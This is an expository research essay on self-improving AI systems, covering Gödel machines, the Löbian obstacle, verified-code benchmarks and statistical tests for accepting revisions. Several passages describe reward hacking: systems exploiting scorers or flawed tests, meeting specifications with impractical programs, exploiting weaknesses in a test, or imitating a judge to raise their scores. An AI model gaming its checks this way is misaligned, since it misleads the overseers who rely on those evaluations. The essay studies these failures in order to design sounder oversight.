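Networks trained only to predict text can develop mechanisms that resemble symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies simple patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. After a few examples with arbitrary words, a language model can complete the pattern with words it has not seen in that role.

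The researchers found that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) replace each word with something like a variable that represents the word's place in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers work out which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers look up the word that belongs to that variable. To test this account, they copied the activity of particular heads from one input to another, and the model's answers changed as the account predicted.

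This weakens the argument that neural networks only associate words with one another. But the rule ABA comes from the examples in the prompt, so it is easy to change by giving the model different ones. A lasting self-revision would have to change the general machinery in the weights that finds and applies such rules, and that is much harder.

Precise changes to the weights are hard to make because a change meant for one question can alter the answers to others. Suppose a weight matrix W turns a vector k, which represents a question, into the answer Wk. If k has length 1, replacing W with W + vkᵀ adds v to this answer. It also adds (kᵀk′)v to the answer to another question, k′. This addition is zero if k and k′ are perpendicular, but if kᵀk′ is 0.3, the second answer receives 30% of the change intended only for the first.

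Ren and colleagues trace this kind of update to the fast-weight programmers of the early 1990s, in which one network learns to change the weights of another. A network can therefore revise one stored item at a time if the items are far enough apart. But a layer that represents questions with 4,000 numbers can hold only 4,000 mutually perpendicular ones. A large model stores far more than 4,000 facts, so most edits will affect other items to some extent.

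Researchers have used similar updates to change individual facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often fail to change other facts that should change with them. If a program stored the tower's city once and looked it up for every answer that depends on it, a single edit would change all those answers.

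Zenil and colleagues say a system must be able to use and alter the law it has learned. Yang and colleagues' variables meet part of that condition, because researchers can locate them and predict what a temporary change will do. But Yang and colleagues don't show that the model can find its own faulty mechanism and repair it permanently. Fan and colleagues' model did repair a damaged weight matrix, but by writing code and running tests.

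### What would count against the claim?

The representation claim could become impossible to refute. A defender can say that any network that improves itself reliably must have built an explicit structure internally, and Zenil and colleagues' functional definition of model synthesis makes this reply easy. The reply is legitimate if someone finds the structure by examining the network, but circular if the improvement is the only evidence for it.

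Zenil and colleagues would accept as a counterexample a system that keeps improving across changing domains while only matching distributions, with neither explicit structure nor an independent test. This is only one of the four possible combinations of having or lacking explicit structure and an independent test, so it covers little of the dispute.

| Explicit structure | Independent test | What sustained improvement would mean |
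|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compatible with both claims |
| No | Yes | Evidence against the representation claim |
| Yes | No | Evidence against the testing claim |
| No | No | Evidence against both, and the counterexample that Zenil and colleagues name |

Their counterexample is also very unlikely to occur because, given the log-loss identity, a system that did nothing but match its own distribution would improve only by luck. The thesis can be refuted in principle, but this refutation would have to overcome an obstacle unrelated to symbols. A system with a good test and no explicit structure would be much more informative.

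Zenil and colleagues also propose an experiment that could produce such evidence. A learner would enter a series of environments that look different but share mechanisms. One might contain falling balls and another sliding blocks, with the same law of force in both. A learner that only matches distributions should have to relearn most of the surface details each time, while one that has learned the law should need less new data with each environment.

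Even if a neural network did well in this experiment, the two sides could still disagree about whether it had constructed a mechanism, so they would have to agree on a criterion beforehand. For example, they could require the system to identify the part of its model it will change and predict the effects on untested cases. A network that kept improving in new environments but repeatedly failed this requirement would be strong evidence against the representation claim. SEAL shows that a network can improve without meeting this requirement, but only on narrow tasks and while forgetting some of what it had learned.

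## Can a system prove that a revision is an improvement?

SEAL's revisions taught its model new passages but gradually made it forget earlier ones. A test detects this damage only if it includes questions about the forgotten passages, whereas a proof covers every case its statement describes, including cases nobody has tried. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program designed around this advantage. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

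### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine is a computer that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment until its last time step, T. Some inputs count as rewards, and a typical goal is to maximise

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

the expected total reward from the current step t onwards. Its software, p, has two parts that share the computer's time. One is any existing method for acting in the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The machine works as follows:

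1. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, the cost of computing and its goal u. They also include the full text of p. This isn't circular, since a program can print its own code.
2. The proof searcher runs many small programs. Each one writes a possible replacement for p, called *switchprog*, and tries to build a proof about it. It can add a line to the proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
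3. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a certain time t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to run p.
4. If it finds such a proof before t₁, it runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

In step 3, the expected utility of continuing to run p includes any better replacements the searcher might find later, because running p means continuing to search. A small gain now does not qualify if it would hinder a larger one later. The machine can replace its goal, but only after proving that the new goal is better according to the old one.

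### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that a formal utility function can express the goal and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never imply a contradiction. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem is almost the same statement. The argument also covers later rewrites by the new program, since their consequences are part of the utility of switching.

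The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the current searcher would go on to find, so it doesn't guarantee the best possible program. A machine that never finds a proof never changes. Consistency is also a weak safeguard in practice, because axioms can be consistent and false. For example, they might state that the memory never fails when it sometimes does, and the machine could then make a harmful rewrite based on a flawless proof. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the axioms describe the real machine and its surroundings. Schmidhuber thinks a realistic version should allow for hardware errors by working with probabilities.

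### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

One reason is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's searcher can give a program of l instructions, chosen from K possible ones, a share of K^(−l) of its time. With 32 possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second could take about 40,000 years to reach that program's first step. The search is optimal only in how its running time grows with the difficulty of the proof, ignoring constant factors such as 2¹⁰⁰. But the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a language model that is good at proofs could search for them instead.

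A better proof searcher still needs a statement it can prove. Suppose an agent is considering two revisions to its code: a faster sorting routine and a new search tool.

The sorting routine has an exact specification. Its output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as often as before, in ascending order. Any list of numbers has only one such arrangement, so if the agent proves that both the old and new routines meet the specification, it has also proved that they return the same output for every input. The agent can also count comparisons. For 1,000 numbers, insertion sort, which puts each number in its place among those already sorted, can need 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never needs more than 8,977. Even with an exact specification, which routine is faster depends on the inputs. If the lists are already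 in order, insertion sort needs 999 comparisons and merge sort about 5,000.

The search tool finds where a program defines a given name. The agent may be able to prove that the tool finds every definition. But the tool is an improvement only if the agent solves more tasks with it. That depends on which tasks users will bring and on how a language model with billions of weights responds to the tool's output. Running the model shows what it does in one case, but nobody has a specification of what it does in general. A Gödel machine could record the results of such runs as facts about its past. To draw conclusions about future tasks, it would need further axioms, for example that past and future tasks come at random from the same source, and its conclusions would then be statistical.

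Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements would have no proof even with unlimited computing power, so the Gödel machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproven improvements after testing them, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Why a system cannot fully trust its own proofs

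Another difficulty would remain even if engineers could specify everything. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove, in a formal system T, that another action is at least as good. One such alternative is to build a successor that works the same way. The designers would justify this choice by arguing that the successor will act only on what T proves, and that whatever T proves is true. The agent can't check the successor's proofs individually, because the successor will find them in situations that haven't arisen yet. The agent therefore has to make the designers' argument itself, which means accepting in T the principle "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S.

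The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that shows what goes wrong. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. To see why, write □S for "T proves S" and suppose that T proves □S → S.

1. There is a sentence L that refers to itself, such that T proves that L is equivalent to □L → S. In words, L means "if T proves L, then S".
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S. It proves □L as well, because a proof of L is something T can verify. Together these give a proof of S. T is strong enough to formalise this whole argument, so it proves □L → □S.
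3. By assumption, T proves □S → S. Combining this with step 2, it proves □L → S.
4. By step 1, that is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore also □L. With step 3, it proves S.

The argument works for any S, so if T accepts the principle for every statement, it proves every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs are worthless. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the agent could justify doing anything.

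ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, doesn't include this principle. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the contradiction but can't justify building a successor that also uses ZFC, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. This is known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face this problem too, along with a related one. A Gödel machine must prove that switching is better than staying as it is, but it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would prove anything, so the machine can't rule out that staying as it is would lead, by luck, to the best possible action. It therefore can't prove that any alternative is strictly better. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, this is harder than he suggests, because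 finding proofs sooner helps only if it is good to act on them.

The obstacle also prevents a mistake. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. If the agent trusts its future proofs, it can reason that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent can wait. But it reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. A solution to the obstacle also has to avoid this paradox.

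### Attempts to get around the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, discussed using a series of formal systems. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite. Starting with a higher system only delays this, and each successor still has to reason with a weaker system than its predecessor.

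Fallenstein later found an infinite series in which each system trusts the next, so the rewriting never has to stop. This trust covers only statements that a single observable counterexample would refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". It doesn't cover "the button gets pressed eventually", which no finite wait can refute. Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could use such a series to compare expected rewards over time. They find this series more promising than the descending one but still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

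Other researchers replace proofs with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That isn't enough by itself, since a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues allows procrastination in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch conditions under which a probabilistic agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions. One condition is that the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it computes its choices.

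Another condition is that the agent's separate choices don't undermine each other. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now, even though it would benefit from a change that made it choose green both times. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their results also concern whether an agent would leave itself unchanged, not whether it could recognise a better successor.

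Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a more practical option, which is to keep the proof checker outside the part of the system that changes. A person, a language model or a search program suggests a change to a running system and supplies a proof, and a small checker admits the change only if the proof is valid. In the paper's main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. A Lean proof shows that existing expressions keep their values, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The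 checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can also revise its rules for admitting changes, but these revisions must pass a similar check one level up.

Current systems can easily accept a fixed checker, so the Löbian obstacle hardly affects them. It would matter for a system that replaced the checker too and had only its own proofs as grounds for trusting the new one. Amin's example guarantees less than a Gödel machine would, because it proves only that a change leaves existing behaviour intact, not that the change is useful.

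### Programs that carry their own proofs

The idea of a small trusted checker is much older. In LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s, any program could propose a proof, but only a small core could certify a theorem. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied a similar idea to software from untrusted sources and called it proof-carrying code. The producer attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, such as reading only the memory it is allowed to read. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so doesn't have to trust the producer. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. This arrangement suits language models because the producer can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound.

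### How often do models write verified programs?

Several benchmarks now measure how well language models write programs with machine-checked proofs in languages such as Lean, Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust). Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean usually requires the author to supply more of it.

*VERINA*, a 2025 benchmark, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in its original evaluation, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. By the end of that year, Harmonic had announced in *Aristotle Learns to Code* that its system, Aristotle, scored 96.8% on the proof part. Aristotle proved 160 statements and disproved 23 with counterexamples, according to Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on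 VERINA*.

Writing both a program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. *P³* (2026) describes a method in which an agent plans the two together. With Gemini 3 Pro, this method solved 72.0% of the VERINA tasks, compared with 60.8% for the better of two other agent set-ups. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 74.6%. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as the computation budget grew by several orders of magnitude.

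In *CLEVER*, a set of 161 Lean problems by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), the model must also write a specification that matches a hidden one. All the methods they tried had difficulty with the full task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a specialised prover that reached 54.0% on the correctness proofs alone, while general reasoning models reached at most 23.6%.

Success also depends heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests nine models on VERINA tasks in Dafny and Verus, and *AlgoVeri* uses the same 77 classical algorithms as tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

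| Tasks | What the system writes | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, Lean | Proof | o3, one attempt | 4.9% |
| VERINA, Lean | Proof or counterexample | Aristotle | 96.8% |
| VERINA, Lean | Program and proof | Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ | 74.6% |
| CLEVER, Lean | Proof | Goedel-Code-Prover | 54.0% |
| VERINA, Dafny | Program and proof | GPT-5 | 76.4% |
| VERINA, Verus | Program and proof | GPT-5 | 30.7% |
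| AlgoVeri, Dafny | Program and proof | Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% |

The rows differ in their tasks, budgets and models, so they don't form a ranking. Even so, the rise from 4.9% to 96.8% within a year suggests that finding proofs for short programs is no longer the main difficulty. Harmonic measured its own system. Most of these tasks also involve a single function, whereas a working agent's code has many interdependent parts. *Vero* (2026) tests coding agents on whole software projects and counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because easy specifications could otherwise inflate the score.

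### When the proof is right but the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't mention the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Adding requirements helps, but each version of the specification can still be incomplete. The table shows outputs that pass for the input 3, 1, 3.

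| The output must | An output that passes | What the specification misses |
|---|---|---|
| Be in ascending order | An empty list | The numbers have to come from the input |
| Also contain the same values as the input | 1, 3 | The input contains 3 twice |
| Also contain each value equally often | 1, 3, 3 | The program may be far too slow |

A program could satisfy the last version by trying every arrangement until it finds one in order, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. *P³* notes that agents sometimes do meet formal specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially. The researchers added an instruction in ordinary language about the expected algorithm or speed, so part of the requirement was again outside the proof.

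Models also leave requirements out when they write their own specifications. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested models on 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. In one set-up with the model Kimi K2.7 Code, the verifier accepted 281 programs, but only 192 of them had a specification that covered every requirement. Almost a third of the accepted programs had therefore been proved correct only against an incomplete specification. In one of the four languages, only 21 of the 71 accepted programs had complete specifications.

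Human experts also make such mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* had to correct parts of CLEVER before using it, even though CLEVER was designed to exclude specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. The 23 statements that Aristotle disproved are about an eighth of VERINA's tasks, and each counterexample means that a program didn't match its specification. *VeriBench* (2026) concludes that formulating the right theorem is at least as serious a bottleneck as proving it.

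No proof checker can detect a requirement that nobody has written down. Thakur and colleagues compare each generated specification with one that experts wrote beforehand. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) compares the logical parts of generated specifications with a reference and, for VERINA, also checks their behaviour on test cases. Both methods depend on someone who already knows what the program should do, and for a new kind of revision there may be no reference to compare against.

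This limits how much a proof can contribute to the testing claim. If a system writes both a revision and its specification, the proof checker can reject a program that doesn't meet the specification, but there is no independent check on the specification itself. Even a correct proof about the system's real goal can have an unwelcome result. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action as fast as possible brings the most reward, a Gödel machine may delete most of its original software, including the proof searcher, because that is an improvement according to its utility function.

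## How can revisions be tested independently?

A proof can show that a new search tool finds every definition in a program, but not that an agent will solve more tasks with it. To test that, someone has to run the agent and count the tasks it solves. The count can be misleading even if nobody cheats, because the system may have influenced the test through its choices, its edits or its habitual mistakes.

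### What makes a test independent?

A test can be independent of a system in four respects.

| Requirement | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test data | Tasks that played no part in choosing the revision | Developers keep the luckiest revision instead of the best one |
| A judge the system can't edit | A grading program on a computer the agent can't reach | The system makes the grading more lenient |
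| A judge with different errors | A program run instead of a second copy of the model | The judge accepts the mistakes the system usually makes |
| People with no stake in the result | An outside group that gains nothing from a high score | Developers choose easy tests or report only good results |

A test can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a chess program can't change the rule for checkmate, but if its developers try hundreds of versions against one opponent and keep the one that scores highest, that score will overstate the version's strength.

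The testing claim requires only that the system doesn't determine the outcome of the test. Preventing the system from editing its judge may not be enough, because any misconceptions the two share can still affect the verdict. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' research agents could not edit their internal reviewer, but the reviewer was a copy of the same model.

### How luck can look like improvement

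Suppose an agent solves half of all possible tasks and proposes 80 revisions, none of which changes how many it can solve. Each version's score on a sample of 60 tasks still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring revision will appear to solve about 66% of tasks.

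| Useless revisions tried | Typical best score on 60 tasks | Typical best score on 1,560 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 52% |
| 80 | 66% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 54% |

On 60 fresh tasks, the winning revision would average 50% again. In real searches, the winner's score reflects both luck and progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks that guided the search, although the starting agent had scored about the same on both.

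Fresh tasks remove the bias but not the noise. To compare two versions on separate samples, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

tasks for each, where p₁ and p₂ are their true success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Confirming a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 tasks per version. If the rise is only half as large, it takes about four times as many.

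Testing both versions on the same tasks usually requires fewer tasks, because those that both solve or both fail don't help to decide between them. Suppose the new version alone solves 10% of the tasks and the old version alone solves another 5%. The difference is again five points, but about 470 shared tasks are enough to decide between them.

### From a high score to an accepted revision

These calculations suggest a procedure for a system that revises itself repeatedly:

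1. Before testing, fix the pass mark and the number of tasks, and save a copy of the current version.
2. Try many revisions on a selection set and choose the most promising one.
3. Run that revision and the current version on the same fresh tasks, under the same conditions.
4. Accept the revision only if it beats the current version by the required margin. Record the attempt even if it fails.
5. Keep the old version, compare it with later ones from time to time, and restore it if a problem appears.

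The third step becomes less reliable with reuse. If each useless revision has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The problem is worse if the system uses its confirmation scores to design the next revision, because the confirmation set then becomes another selection set. Fresh tasks for every attempt would prevent that, but good tasks take a lot of work to make. SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the coding benchmark, has only 500 tasks.

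### Why a growing system can outrun its evidence

Another way to make reuse safe is to limit what the system can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure a system's flexibility by its capacity. Their main measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a collection of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least k" have a capacity of 1 rather than 2, because no such rule can label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

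The main example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and the collection of all such polynomials has a capacity of d + 1. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its results on the data it has. Suppose it has 20 examples whose labels come from coin tosses. Each increase improves its results on these examples, and by degree 19 it can match all 20 labels, but its accuracy on new examples remains 50%. The learner can also switch training methods, which changes how it searches among the polynomials but doesn't add to its capacity.

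Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to the collection of all rules that a system could reach through its own revisions. The system keeps a learning guarantee if and only if the capacity of the whole collection stays below a fixed limit. The guarantee means that a known number of examples is enough to come close to the best rule in the collection, with high probability, whatever process generated the data. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because a system that can move among enough versions could match any set of labels, even if each version has a single fixed rule and therefore a capacity of zero.

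They turn this into two gates that every revision must pass:

- **Capacity cap.** The new version must belong to a collection with a capacity of at most K, which the designers chose before anyone saw the validation data.
- **Validation margin.** On separate validation data, the new version's error must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here, except with a small probability δ, every rule in the collection has a measured error within ε of its true error. The old version's true error could be ε lower than measured, and the new version's could be ε higher. Subtracting 2ε allows for both, so τ is a real improvement. With n validation examples, ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). If the constant is 1, K is 10 and δ is 5%, then 1,300 examples give an ε of ten percentage points, and a revision has to reduce the measured error by more than 20 points. With 130,000 examples,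 it has to reduce the measured error by more than two points.

In return, the same validation data can test any number of revisions, because ε covers every rule in the collection at once. The margin also limits how many revisions can pass. If the error starts at 50%, can't go below 10%, and falls by at least two percentage points with each accepted revision, at most 20 can pass.

Under the theorem, a system without a cap lacks a worst-case guarantee, but it may still do well on new data. Large neural networks often do, despite having enough capacity to memorise their training data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging source, but an agent's revisions may change which tasks people give it.

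The cap is also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem to find capacity measures that remain valid when several parts of an agent change together. For code, counting the possible programs gives a rough upper bound. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, and a collection of N rules has a capacity of at most log₂ N, so these programs have a capacity of at most L. The bound also applies to a scaffold that calls a language model, as long as the model's weights and any random choices stay fixed. But a 1,000-character scaffold takes about 8,000 bits, so guaranteeing an ε of ten points would require hundreds of thousands of validation tasks.

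For a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the same count gives 112 billion, far too large to be useful. A short program is therefore easier to cap than a free choice of weights. But the advantage comes from the revision being short, not from it being readable. When Fan and colleagues' model edited its weights with a few lines of code, the number of possible edits of that length was also limited.

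### Giving a self-revising system an error budget

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of error instead of the system's capacity. Its Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a revision only on statistical evidence that it is an improvement, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof. In the revised version of September 2026, the system has an error budget of 5% for its whole lifetime. The kth revision to reach a confirmation test may use 5%/(k(k+1)), so the first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a revision that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, no matter how many the system tries. Revisions that fail a screening test, which takes little compute, use none of the budget.

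Testers may also want to stop early when the result seems clear, which would invalidate an ordinary test. One of Wu and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by working like a series of bets. A tester starts with $1 and, before each comparison, bets 20% of the current total that the new version will do better. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. The tester can therefore check the total at any time and accept the first revision once it reaches $40, which takes 21 wins in a row or a longer series that includes losses.

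This test can miss real improvements. A revision that wins 55% of comparisons is better, but with 20% bets the money typically shrinks slightly over time. With 10% bets it typically grows by about 0.5% per comparison and reaches $40 after roughly 740 comparisons.

The shrinking budget also makes later revisions harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculate that the betting test, limited to 512 comparisons, has a 28.7% chance of accepting that 55% revision at the usual 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance if it is the tenth revision to reach confirmation. Even the best possible test with 512 comparisons would accept the tenth only 14.6% of the time. They also prove that the system will accept only a finite number of revisions if every test has the same limited amount of evidence of this kind.

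Larger tests can make up for the smaller budget shares, and the required size grows fairly slowly. If the first test needs 1,560 tasks per version to detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the tenth needs about 3,400 and the hundredth about 5,500. A bigger difficulty is that improvements may get smaller, since halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed.

### What the error budget achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that estimates areas under curves and can change its own settings. They simulated 2,000 runs. When the program adopted any change that did well in a short screening test, 76.5% of runs included at least one harmful change. With confirmation tests and the error budget, none did. The final success rate was 77.7% with these additions and 75.8% without them, but they required about nine times as many evaluations.

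However, a simpler policy that confirmed each change at the 5% level, without a lifetime budget, also made no errors and used slightly fewer resources. In this experiment, the benefit came from confirming changes on fresh evidence.

In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage. The budget also made the system miss more real improvements and end with lower performance. When improvements were small, the system accepted an average of 0.3 of them per run instead of 1.3.

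The experiment closest to actual self-revision used an image classifier. The system trained three copies of its current network with different learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step. It chose the best copy on one set of images and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from another set. In the first round, the new network alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old one alone on 954, so the system accepted the new weights. In the second round, the best copy gained 0.43 points on the first set, but on draws from the other set it alone was right 401 times and the current network alone 405 times, so the system kept its current weights.

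A final check on 12,804 unused images supported both decisions. The accepted network scored 77.35%, compared with 65.36% for the original. The rejected one scored 77.39%, practically the same as the network it would have replaced. This was only one run with two attempts, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions. Still, the run shows that a system can test changes to its weights independently without understanding them, which supports the testing claim but not the representation claim.

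The method's history shows why testers should keep the old version and rerun it. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. According to the revised version, that figure used a different baseline, and the properly matched comparison gives a gain of 1.5 points. The revised version no longer lists this result, or two other gains from 2025, as certified improvements.

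Wu and colleagues' rule works for systems of any capacity but needs fresh evidence for each test, while Wang and colleagues' gates can reuse evidence but need a cap on the system's capacity. Both depend on a sound test, because an error budget can't correct a badly chosen goal, leaked test data or a judge that has changed.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), Biswa Sengupta adapts the error budget to a language model that edits its own scaffold, such as its step limit or its written guidance on strategy. Each accepted edit may change the situations the agent later faces, so the test has to correct for this shift, and the system rejects an edit when the result is uncertain. Sengupta does not claim to have proved that the combined system is safe, because the model that proposes the edits may learn to exploit any remaining weakness in the test.

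### When the benchmark is wrong

AI systems have raised their scores by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task better. A benchmark can also be wrong before any system tries to exploit it. SWE-bench Verified seemed unusually trustworthy because, in 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each, and kept the 500 they considered fair.

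OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each one. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

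If a correct solution always failed on those 82 problems, a perfect agent would score only 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. At 80.9%, an agent still fails about 96 problems, and up to 82 of these could have flawed tests. Further progress at that level might therefore come from guessing or remembering what a faulty test expects, instead of programming better.

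The audit casts less doubt on results at lower scores. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50%, both agents were scored on the same tests, and most of the tasks were not among those OpenAI found to be flawed. Flawed tests also make real improvements look smaller. If they reject every solution to 16.4% of the tasks, a true rise from 50% to 55% appears as a rise from 41.8% to 46.0%, and detecting it takes about 2,200 tasks per version instead of 1,560.

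But a flawed test is more dangerous in a system that revises itself than in a fixed one. Suppose a test accepts only one name for a new function, and the task description doesn't mention the name. Developers measuring a fixed agent lose one data point. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score may learn to look for such names and carry this habit into every later version. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolved agents' gains on the other benchmark are therefore the better evidence.

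The replacement benchmark also had problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew its endorsement after finding that about 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were vague or misleading. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

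### Do different models make different mistakes?

When no program can score the work, the easiest judge to find is a second model. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20% of bad revisions. If their errors are independent, all three will accept a bad revision only 0.8% of the time. But if a shared flaw causes half of each judge's errors, and those errors fall on the same revisions, all three will accept a bad revision about 10% of the time. Adding more judges with the same flaw can't lower that below 10%.

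In Zenil and colleagues' comparison of 26 language models, errors seemed more alike within families than between them, which gives some reason to expect such overlap. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. But their original test, which compared the weights the models seemed to give to different simple rules, showed no family effect, with correlations of 0.19 within families and 0.21 between them.

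*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a larger 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there are four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Some of the excess is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would affect human judges too. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So a stronger judge from another company may be less independent than it appears.

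Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A system that revised itself to raise its score from such a judge might do so by becoming more like the judge.

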